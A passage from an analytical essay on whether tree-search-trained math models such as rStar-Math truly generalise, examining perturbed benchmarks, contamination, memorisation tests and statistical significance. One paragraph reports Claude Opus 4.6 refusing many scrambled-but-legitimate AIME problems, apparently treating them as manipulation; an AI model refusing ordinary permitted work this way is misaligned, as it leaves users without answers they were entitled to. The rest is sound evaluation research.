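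This is a concern for tree search research because MCTS-DPO trained on problems from the MATH training set, and rStar-Math took many of its problems from MetaMath and NuminaMath. Search gives a model new solutions to these problems, but the model can still memorise those solutions.

The hard edits lowered the scores of all 18 models in the study, but these drops are weaker evidence of memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 29.3 points on the training problems and 34.8 on the test problems, and o1-mini lost 14.6 and 17.4. If memorising particular training problems had caused these losses, they should have been larger on the training set. Much of the drop must come from the extra difficulty the editors deliberately added.

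Some errors show a model applying a familiar method where it no longer fits. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a particular order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. That cuts the probability to 1/36, because only two of the six orders put the middle person second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 10 of 20 attempts, and about three of those failures came from reducing the new condition to the old one. From a sample of 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimate that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's on problems where the model had solved an easier version.

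Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered question. This helped nearly every model with the simple edits. With the hard edits, the example gave the models useful ideas for some problems but misled them on others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would do similar harm. In that case, search traces could reduce the harm if they taught several methods, or increase it if they reinforced only the one with the highest Q-value. The study did not include a model trained on search traces.

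### How newer models respond

The best models of 2026 are much harder to confuse by changing the wording. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or mixing two problems together, and told the models how to restore the text. Accuracy fell by only 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, possibly because its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate it.

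These drops are weak evidence about mathematical ability. Gemini solved 99% of AIME 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, and 65% when it ran up and down columns. The problems were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from reading the text. The test also can't detect memorised answers, since none of the answers change. The open models' scores may be low partly because Golikov and colleagues counted any response that reached 32,000 tokens as a failure, and restoring the text uses some of those tokens.

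*BrokenArXiv*, a benchmark by the MathArena team at ETH Zurich, tests how models respond when asked to prove a false statement. The first editions altered true results from new research papers, and the latest ones use conjectures that a new paper has refuted. A model that always admits it can't find a proof scores 66.7%, and it can score higher only by recognising that statements are false. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% in the October 2026 edition and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 58.0%. In the August edition, GPT-6.1 Sol did not claim to have proved any of the false statements.

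The choice of problems and alterations can matter more than the choice of model. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) compared four open models on competition problems and found that, in all 20 pairs of results, models tested on the same problem either both withstood the alterations or both failed. An added contradiction usually decided the outcome. The sample is small, but it suggests that score drops on different perturbed benchmarks are not comparable, and that comparing two training methods requires testing them on exactly the same variants.

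### Problems written after training

A model cannot have memorised a problem that did not exist when it was trained, so *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new competitions and published the results on a public leaderboard. It ran the models within hours or days of each competition's release, took four answers per problem and marked any model that came out after the contest. The first report covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025.

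They also used the new contests to check older ones for contamination. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 may differ in difficulty, so they used human results to adjust for this when comparing a model's scores. Suppose contestants at a certain rank solved 60% of the problems one year and 50% the next. A model that scores 50% on the newer exam should then score about 60% on the older one. If it scores 75% on the older exam, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra 15 points.

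Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicts, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, did so by about 40. The discrepancy was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data. The method assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models equally, which may not be true if, for example, one exam has more geometry. The HMMT result makes it less likely that this assumption fails in general, and the choice of topics can't easily explain a 40-point discrepancy. rStar-Math's AIME scores all come from the 2024 exam.

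New problems can still resemble published ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the internet and found similar versions of eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and of one HMMT problem. The first AIME problem asks in which number bases 17 divides 97. In base $b$ these numbers are $b+7$ and $9b+7$, and someone had already asked on Quora when $b+7$ divides $9b+7$. Most of the eight were among the easier problems, so they had little effect on the results. Contest writers also reuse a limited stock of techniques, so a new exam tests models on familiar kinds of problems. A hard edit instead tests whether a model notices that a familiar method no longer works.

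In 2025, models could already do well on problems they had not seen. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on HMMT, compared with 84.4% and 66.8% for the top 1% of human contestants, although it came out after both contests and so may have seen the problems. LIMO and s1.1, which were each fine-tuned on about a thousand long solutions, scored around 50% on AIME 2025, and 30.0% and 37.5% respectively on HMMT. A small amount of training without tree search can therefore be enough for a respectable score on a new exam. However, MathArena did not test the model they started from, so its results don't show how much the fine-tuning helped.

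These exams no longer separate the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 98.1% on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard by April 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test. MathArena has also retired its competitions and now takes questions from recent research papers. In ArXivMath, one of its benchmarks, each question has a single final answer. MathArena releases a new edition nearly every month and retires it after three months. Of the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition, 25 came from papers that had settled an open problem. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.4% of the October questions correctly. Dekoninck and colleagues found that a model almost always scores about the same on editions from before and after the model's release, which would be unlikely if contamination were raising its scores on the earlier editions.

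They also used such questions to measure the effect of training. They collected nearly 6,000 questions from older papers, had Qwen3.6-35B answer them, and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B on the answers. On questions from April and May 2026, the small model improved by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points at judging whether BrokenArXiv statements were true. Research on tree search needs this kind of comparison, which tests the same model on problems from new papers before and after training, but this study did not use search traces.

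### Search-trained models on new problems

The papers that introduced rStar-Math, AlphaMath and MCTS-DPO came out before MATH-Perturb and AIME 2025, and no later study appears to have tested their models on either. AlphaProof's three proofs at the 2024 IMO are the clearest success of a search-trained system on new problems. But AlphaProof needed search and days of extra training to find them, so they don't show what its network could do alone.

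DeepSearch, a reinforcement learning system with built-in tree search, comes closest to filling the gap. Wu and colleagues report gains of 2.5 points on AIME 2025 and 1.9 on AIME 2024. If training had only helped the model recall old problems, the gain might have been smaller on the newer test.

Two things weaken this evidence. The 2025 exam had been public for months when Wu and colleagues trained their model, although the training set's makers had removed problems that overlapped with common benchmarks. Wu and colleagues also report the results of longer training without search only as averages over several benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the gain on AIME 2025 came from search. Even the basic version of MCTS, which lowered the average over all six benchmarks, raised the AIME 2025 score by 1.1 points.

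Some newer studies use more suitable tests. *TreeAdv* (2026), which arranges a model's attempts in a tree during reinforcement learning, includes AIME, HMMT and two other contests from 2025 among its ten benchmarks. *Seirênes* (2026), which trains a model to ignore distracting text, uses both the simple and the hard edits from MATH-Perturb.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train one copy of a base model on traces from tree search and another on an equal number of sampled traces generated by the same policy for the same problems. Training a third copy on just enough solutions to learn how to present an answer would show how much of any gain comes from format. The base model should have public pretraining data or at least a known cut-off date. Qwen2.5 would be a poor choice because there is evidence that it memorised part of MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test set.

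All three copies would then answer four sets of questions without a verifier or search: original problems, problems with simple edits, problems with hard edits, and an exam written after the cut-off date. The originals should include some of the training problems, as they do in MATH-Perturb. The key measurement is the search-trained copy's lead over the copy trained on sampled traces, because both face the same extra difficulty. In Guan and colleagues' comparison with the best of 32 samples, that lead was 5 points on MATH. The table shows how a lead of that size might change under three simple explanations.

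| What search traces taught | Lead on originals | Lead on simple edits | Lead on hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular problems | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Methods, but not when to use them | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Methods and when to use them | +5 | +5 | +5 |

The hard edits must not be so hard that both copies score close to zero, because the lead would then disappear whatever they have learned. The experiment would also need several training runs of each copy to allow for chance, and many more variants than MATH-Perturb provides, because 5 points on 279 problems is only 14 problems.

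rStar-Math's policy writes its steps in Python, and a loop that checks every ticket from 1 to 99 handles multiples of 6 and 10 as easily as multiples of 3 and 5. This is useful, but it could hide whether the model noticed that the old method no longer works. Researchers should therefore test such a model both with and without running its code.

If Guan and colleagues kept the models they fine-tuned on sampled traces and on search traces, running both on MATH-Perturb and AIME 2025 could give a rough comparison without any new training. The search-trained model would still have the advantage of more compute and more solved problems, and the doubts about Qwen2.5 would remain. But if the search-trained model's lead disappeared on the altered problems, that would be strong evidence against broad transfer.

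## Contamination as an explanation

Contamination means that a model's training data contain test problems or their solutions. It can make a model look far more capable than it is. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes how GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that the programming site Codeforces had published before 5 September 2021, but solved none of those published after that date.

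Training on a benchmark's own training problems is a milder concern. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this task contamination when it happens in pretraining. A model that has seen only three school word problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can complete a familiar pattern. rStar-Math trained on MATH training problems by design, so the open question is whether its training data also included test problems.

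### Routes into rStar-Math

Pretraining is the hardest source of contamination to rule out. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rStar-Math's main base model, was trained on a huge amount of web text, and some GitHub repositories store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. The model came out in September 2024, when MATH, the 2023 AMC and the 2024 AIME were already public.

Test problems could also have entered the training data through the problems collected for the search. MetaMath reworks problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, so it should contain test problems only where a benchmark's training and test sets overlap. NuminaMath is riskier because it gathers competition problems from across the web and appeared after the 2024 AIME. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) notes that many open mathematics collections recombine the same few sources, including the AIME. But Guan and colleagues took their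 AIME and AMC test problems from files that NuminaMath's publisher had labelled as validation sets, so the publisher had a reason to keep those problems out of the main collection.

The synthetic problems could also have added test problems to the training data. GPT-4, which wrote them, was probably trained on some of the test problems, so it could have reproduced one from memory when asked for something similar to a training problem. The filter, which kept problems on which GPT-4's solutions agreed, might have kept such copies more often than new problems, because a model is likely to be more consistent on problems it was trained on.

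The verifier is exposed to all these sources of contamination. It began as the fine-tuned policy, so it may retain what Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorised in pretraining. It was also trained on the same collection of problems. If it has memorised the right answer to a test problem, it can pick that answer out of 64 traces even when the policy reached it by luck.

In their January 2025 paper, Guan and colleagues report no check for overlap between the training problems and the tests. They write that the training set comes mainly from public datasets, with "no specific optimizations for these benchmarks", but this describes their intention rather than a check. The instructions in their code repository don't include a decontamination step either. They may have checked without reporting it. Such omissions were common. An October 2024 review of 30 prominent language models, cited in *Towards a Standard,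 Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, found that only nine came with information about overlap between training and test data.

A search for matching text would miss many copies. For example, "Count the whole numbers from 1 to 99 that 3 or 5 divides" is the problem from the worked tree, reworded so that the two versions share almost no phrases. For each candidate problem, *DeepMath-103K* retrieved the five test problems closest in meaning and used a language model to judge whether any of them was the same problem or a paraphrase.

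### What the base model had memorised

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the DeepSearch team) investigated why reinforcement learning had raised Qwen2.5 models' mathematics scores in other researchers' experiments, even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. The same training had done little for Meta's Llama. Qwen may have been so strong in mathematics that almost any training helped it, or it may have memorised the benchmarks.

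To test for memorisation, the researchers cut problems off partway through. They measured how often a model reproduced the missing text word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

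The table shows the results when the models received the first 60% of each problem, along with Qwen's accuracy on the complete problems. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rest reproduced | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: answered from 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: answered from full text | Llama-3.1-8B: rest reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 43.4 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
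| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of 273 of the 500 MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025 or the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, both released after the model. The two AIME exams make the cleanest comparison because they have the same style and length. MinervaMath is older than the model, so a public test isn't necessarily memorised.

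Llama-3.1-8B is a good control for reproducing text but a poor one for answers, since it solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 even with the full problems. Its instruction-tuned version, a better control for answers, solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, keeping about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters. The 15.0% also shows that a right answer to a shortened problem isn't always a sign of memorisation, since some problems have predictable endings and some answers are easy to guess.

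Newer Qwen models show the same pattern. Qwen3-14B-Base, which Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues used as the starting point for their training experiments, reproduced the endings of 43.6% of MATH-500 problems, 33.3% of AIME 2024 problems and no AIME 2025 problems. The scores outside mathematics in those experiments don't depend on these tests, but the Transferability Index does, because it divides by the gain in mathematics.

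### Training with meaningless rewards

Wu and colleagues then repeated the random-reward experiment. Training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, as did rewarding a common wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved little or got worse.

Much of Qwen's apparent gain came from the prompt. The researchers had started with Qwen's official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's question. The base model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% when given only the problem. Training largely restored the performance the model already had without the template.

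To find out whether meaningless rewards would also work on problems that the model could not have memorised, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic. One of its problems is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365$$

Each problem combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps. Few attempts match such an answer to the last decimal, so the correct reward gives partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and a true answer $b$, it is

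$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the problem above earns 0.9998, and 8585 earns about 0.5.

Training used 700 five-step problems and, separately, 700 ten-step problems, with 300 of each kept for validation. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. Even with correct rewards, Llama never beat the best of 16 attempts by its own untrained version, so Qwen seems to be better at arithmetic as well as more contaminated.

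The contrast supports memorisation as the explanation for the MATH-500 gains, but the two experiments differ in more than contamination. MATH-500 covers many kinds of problem rather than just arithmetic, and the experiments used different correct rewards. Random rewards might have strengthened a habit that helps on MATH-500 but not on long sums. Wu and colleagues argue against this because the wording of the model's MATH-500 answers changed less under random rewards than under correct ones.

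They also propose a mechanism, based on a limit in their RL method. One update can move a token's probability only to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and random rewards push it about equally in both directions. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so the limit doesn't restrain increases. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, including memorised answers, and would do the same for a well-learned skill. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also examines how this kind of training activates memorised shortcuts.

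### The case against rStar-Math's gains

These findings suggest an argument that rStar-Math's higher scores are partly an illusion:

1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the test problems and their solutions before rStar-Math used it.
2. Fine-tuning can bring out memorised answers that the base model did not give when first tested.
3. Higher scores after fine-tuning therefore need not mean better reasoning.

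The evidence for the first premise is strong for MATH-500, the AMC and AIME 2024, but Wu and colleagues did not test the rStar-Math paper's other benchmarks, such as OlympiadBench and GSM8K.

The second premise is less certain. The random-reward results support it for RL, but rStar-Math's policy was trained by SFT, which lacks the limit on updates described above. SFT could still bring out memorised answers by teaching the model a format for giving them. Qwen lost 21.6 points when given an unfamiliar template, which shows how much format can matter. Yet when shown only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen team's fine-tuned version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, answered 31.8%, compared with the base model's 53.6%. Fine-tuning may have weakened its memory of the test, or only taught it to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it.

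The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is modest. A model can both memorise a problem and learn to solve it, so the argument does not establish how much of the gain, if any, comes from recall.

### The zero on AIME 2024

Wu and colleagues found that the base model solved four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (13.3%) with a bare prompt and three with the chat template. Guan and colleagues report that the same model solved none, which seems to leave no memorized answers for fine-tuning to bring out. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, the model also gave four correct answers when it received only the first 40% of each problem. Averaged over 16 sampled attempts, it answered 18.3% of the full problems correctly and 14.2% of those cut to 40%. For AIME 2025, the corresponding averages were 6.9% and zero. Most of the base model's success on AIME 2024 may therefore have been recall.

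The base model scored zero under Guan and colleagues' test conditions, so it wasn't already giving these answers, and something in the training made the final policy's eight correct answers possible. If the policy had needed only a familiar format to recall memorized answers, most of the gain should have come in round one, when it learned to write solutions in the required Python form. Instead, the round-one policy solved one problem, and the later ones solved three, five and eight.

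Recall from pretraining doesn't easily explain that gradual rise, but near-copies of test problems in the training set could. The search solved more olympiad-level training problems in each round, so a copy of a hard test problem would have been more likely to enter the training data in a later round. MathArena also found that many models do suspiciously well on AIME 2024, which is another reason to give this exam little weight.

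### Search traces against other traces

Guan and colleagues compared training sets by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each one, so every model had the same pretraining. Fine-tuning on MetaMath's published solutions lowered the MATH score from 58.8% to 55.2%, which means that fine-tuning on mathematics evidently doesn't bring out memorised answers automatically.

Guan and colleagues' MATH scores come from MATH-500, so they can be compared with the 72.2% that Wu and colleagues measured for the base model.

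| Training traces | MATH-500 (%) | Change from 58.8% | Change from 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | 55.2 | −3.6 | −17.0 |
| NuminaMath | 69.6 | +10.8 | −2.6 |
| Random samples | 72.4 | +13.6 | +0.2 |
| Best of 32 samples | 73.4 | +14.6 | +1.2 |
| Search traces | 78.4 | +19.6 | +6.2 |

Only the search traces produced a clear gain from the higher starting point. The last column mixes two test procedures, but they seem to give similar results for models that don't need a special prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Guan and colleagues reported 82.6%, and Wu and colleagues measured 82.2% with the template and 83.6% without it.

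Memorization during pretraining can't alone explain why search traces did better than the others, unless training on them made the model better at recalling what it had memorized. Contamination in the training problems could still explain the difference, because each method could use only the problems it had solved, and search may have solved near-copies of test problems that the other methods missed. The lead over the best of 32 samples on MATH-500 is 25 problems, so 25 near-copies would be enough to produce it, or 0.003% of a 747,000-problem collection.

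But the copies could create that lead only if most of them were problems that the search solved and sampling did not. This seems unlikely for MATH, since the search had solved 89% of MATH-level training problems by round three, which suggests that few were much too hard for the policy. It is more plausible for the AIME, where the lead is only four problems and the relevant training problems are much harder.

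Researchers could help settle whether contamination explains the search-trained model's lead by comparing the models separately on the 273 MATH-500 problems whose endings the base model reproduced and on the other 227. If the search-trained model led only on the 273, memorisation would be the likely cause. A similar lead on the other 227 would be hard to attribute to pretraining, though the collected problems could still contain copies of the test problems.

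### Phi3-mini's improvement

Microsoft pretrained Phi3-mini separately, so it did not start with what Qwen had memorized. Its policy still gained 26.6 points on MATH from training on the traces from Qwen's search. Those traces cover only the collected problems, so they could have passed on the answer to a test problem only if the collection included that problem or a very similar one. Qwen's pretraining therefore can't be the sole cause of rStar-Math's gains.

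However, Phi3-mini may have memorised test problems during its own pretraining. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measured contamination on MATH in four other small models and reported scores of 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B, 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with about 14.8% for a baseline model, Pythia-1.4B. It also found signs of memorisation on GSM8K, which disappeared when the researchers kept the problems' wording but redefined the arithmetic operators. Phi3-mini was not tested, but contamination is clearly not limited to Qwen, and a Llama model is not automatically a clean control.

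The collected problems, which Phi3-mini shared with the three Qwen models, are the other possible source of contamination. If they include copies of test problems, all four models would have improved for the same reason, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

Phi3-mini reached 86.4% with search, but the Qwen-based verifier that chose those answers could have relied on test problems that Qwen had memorised. Repeating the search with a verifier built on an uncontaminated model would help show how much of the extra 18.4 points depends on that memorisation, provided the two verifiers were equally good on problems that neither model had memorised.

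## Overfitting to benchmarks and chance

A model can overfit to a benchmark, improving its score without getting much better at mathematics in general, even if it has never seen any of the benchmark's problems. AIME answers, for example, are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the exam draws on a limited range of topics and methods. A model that learns to answer in this form and to try the usual methods first may do better on the AIME than on an equally hard exam in a different style. Removing copied problems from the training data prevents contamination but not this kind of overfitting.

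Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training problems gives nearly the same test score as training directly on the test problems. MCTS-DPO and CPL both trained models on the GSM8K and MATH training sets, so high scores on the matching tests could reflect either broader mathematical learning or only close preparation for those tests. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

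Researchers can overfit to a test too, by using its scores to choose between versions of a model. Aichberger and colleagues chose among saved versions of their DART model by AIME score, and they call the results "exploratory, evaluation-selected". If four versions are equally good, and luck makes their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average.

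Their error ranges don't account for this choice. For the models trained on OpenMathInstruct-2 problems, the range on the 2022–23 AIME is 18% to 30% with DART solutions and 17% to 27% with sampled ones. These ranges cover only chance in which 32 answers the researchers drew for each problem, so they also leave out chance in training and in which problems the exams contained.

### How much a small test can show

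If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

rStar-Math's policy solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, or 26.7%, with a standard error of about 8 points. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary between exams of the same kind. The 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 44%. With search and a verifier, the system solved 16 problems, and the interval is 36% to 70%. Guan and colleagues report that this system beat OpenAI's o1-preview by 8.7 points, which is less than the standard error of the system's score, about 9 points.

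The next table applies the same formula to differences between two models. The rStar-Math rows compare training on search traces with training on the best of 32 samples, and the CPL rows compare the final model with its base model. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of less than two standard errors could easily be chance.

| Comparison | Test | Lead in problems | Standard error (points) | Lead in standard errors |
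|---|---|---|---|---|
| rStar-Math | AIME 2024 | 4 of 30 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| rStar-Math | MATH-500 | 25 of 500 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| rStar-Math | OlympiadBench | 16 of 675 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| CPL | HumanEval | 20 of 164 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| CPL | GPQA | 17 of 198 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| CPL | ARC-C | 47 of 1,172 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| CPL | BBH | 114 of 6,511 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| CPL | MMLU-STEM | 69 of 3,130 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

### Comparing answers to the same questions

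These calculations treat the two models as if they had answered different questions, but they answered the same ones, and a hard question tends to be hard for both. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by looking only at the questions on which the models disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that a paired test can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired test can.

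For right-or-wrong answers, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test. If one model alone solves $a$ problems and the other alone solves $b$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and $z$ will be beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. When there are only a few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

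The search model's lead on AIME 2024 is not statistically significant, whichever problems the two models solved. The published totals don't show how often the models disagreed. At best for the search model, it solved all four problems that the other model solved, plus four more. If two equally good models disagreed on four problems, one of them would solve all four 12.5% of the time. If the models had no solved problems in common, the split would be 8–4, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time.

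The MATH-500 lead is stronger evidence. It would be significant at the 5% level if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 160 of the 500 problems. Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 184, and two copies of one base model trained on the same problem collection probably disagree on far fewer. The OlympiadBench lead would be significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 67 of the 675 problems, which seems unlikely because each model fails more than half of them.

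Pairing would help less with CPL's GPQA result. The base model scored at chance, so its correct answers were probably spread almost randomly across the questions and overlapped little with CPL's.

Even correct calculations can leave out some of the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation programs are 40% to 60% too small. Making many comparisons also produces some large differences by chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs.

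### Several gains in the same direction

None of CPL's five gains outside mathematics is conclusive alone, but together they are much more convincing. If $k$ tests use separate questions, their gains can be combined by expressing each in standard errors, adding them, and dividing by $\sqrt{k}$. The result for CPL is more than 4, so luck in the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the overall gain.

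This doesn't rule out luck in training, because all five scores come from the same trained model. A worse training run would probably have lowered all five. Wang and colleagues report one final model, so the results don't show how much training runs vary.

CPL's lead over Self-Explore, which doesn't use tree search, is much less certain. On GPQA, the lead is one question. Across the four tests other than HumanEval, the combined lead is about 1.2 standard errors.

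ReST-MCTS\*'s leads over two other training methods were small but consistent. It came first on both GPQA and C-Eval Hard with all three models. If the three methods were equally good, a given one would have a 1 in 729 chance of coming first in six independent comparisons. The two tests of each model are not independent because they share a training run, so counting each model only once gives a more cautious figure of 1 in 27.

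### Running the same test again

A language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so its score can change when you run the same test again. A number called the seed starts the sequence of random choices. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

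Test settings also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes the least probable tokens, moved them by up to 8. One model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, although most differences between programs were smaller. Leaving out the chat template lowered the scores of models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

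Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. This reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from using only 30 problems. DeepSearch's scores are averages over 32 answers per problem. If single runs vary by 5 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points from run-to-run variation alone. DeepSearch's gain of 1.9 points on AIME 2024 is about one and a half times that standard error.

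Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under consistent conditions. The table shows average AIME scores for several of these models and the models they were trained from.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | RL | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| LIMR | RL | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RL | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |
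| s1.1-7B | SFT | 12.3 → 19.0 | 7.3 → 21.0 |
| OpenThinker | SFT | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

The original Open-RS report described gains of 10 to 15 points, but none of the three models was significantly better than its starting model in the new tests. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting. Contamination could also explain it, because LIMR started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had memorised some of the 2024 exam.

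They conclude that SFT generalises better than RL, but the models they compare differ in more than training method. s1.1-7B and OpenThinker learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, while the RL models learned from their own attempts. The quality of DeepSeek-R1's solutions may explain much of the difference. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero also show that RL gains can carry over to a newer exam.

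SFT can also lead to overfitting. OpenThinker2 scored far higher than the first OpenThinker on AIME 2024 (53.0%) and AIME 2025 (41.0%), but lower on MATH-500 (81.6% against 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9% against 55.6%). Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this pattern to the choice of training data, and point out that the developers did not include the tests with lower scores in their announcement.

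Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested how details that evaluation reports often leave out affect scores. They averaged scores over 64 answers per question, and repeating the test under identical conditions changed the scores by at most 1.4 points. Using a different published version of the AIME problems, with diagrams described differently or left out, changed them by up to 3.9 points. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed them by less than 2 points.

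The order of the options on GPQA had a larger effect, usually more than 5 points. Models did best when the correct answer was always option A, as it is by default in some evaluation programs. CPL's GPQA gain is 8.6 points, so a fair comparison requires both models to see the options in the same order. Even then, if the correct answer is always the same option, a model could raise its score by choosing that option more often, without learning any science.

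### Weak baselines

A gain can also look large because the starting score is too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that, in most of them, the scores reported for the models before this training were well below the official ones. The problem also occurs outside language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 had understated how well the standard methods perform.

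Base models are particularly easy to underestimate because they are trained to produce plausible continuations of text, whether or not those continuations are correct. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes a wrong answer and then explains why it is wrong, as a textbook might. A grading program that checks only the answer counts this as a failure of reasoning.

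Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured new base scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table compares rStar-Math's policy, answering alone, with both sets of base scores.

| Test | Base, Guan and colleagues (%) | Base, Hochlehnert and colleagues (%) | rStar-Math policy (%) | Published gain | Gain from newer base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 26.7 | +26.7 | +6.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 22.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 | +25.0 | −8.7 |
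| MATH-500 | 58.8 | 64.3 | 78.4 | +19.6 | +14.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.8 | 29.0 | 47.1 | +25.3 | +18.1 |

On the AIME, the gain shrinks to less than two problems, and on the AMC the base model beats the trained policy. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the original AIME score of zero, because the base model's scores varied by only 3.8 points between runs.

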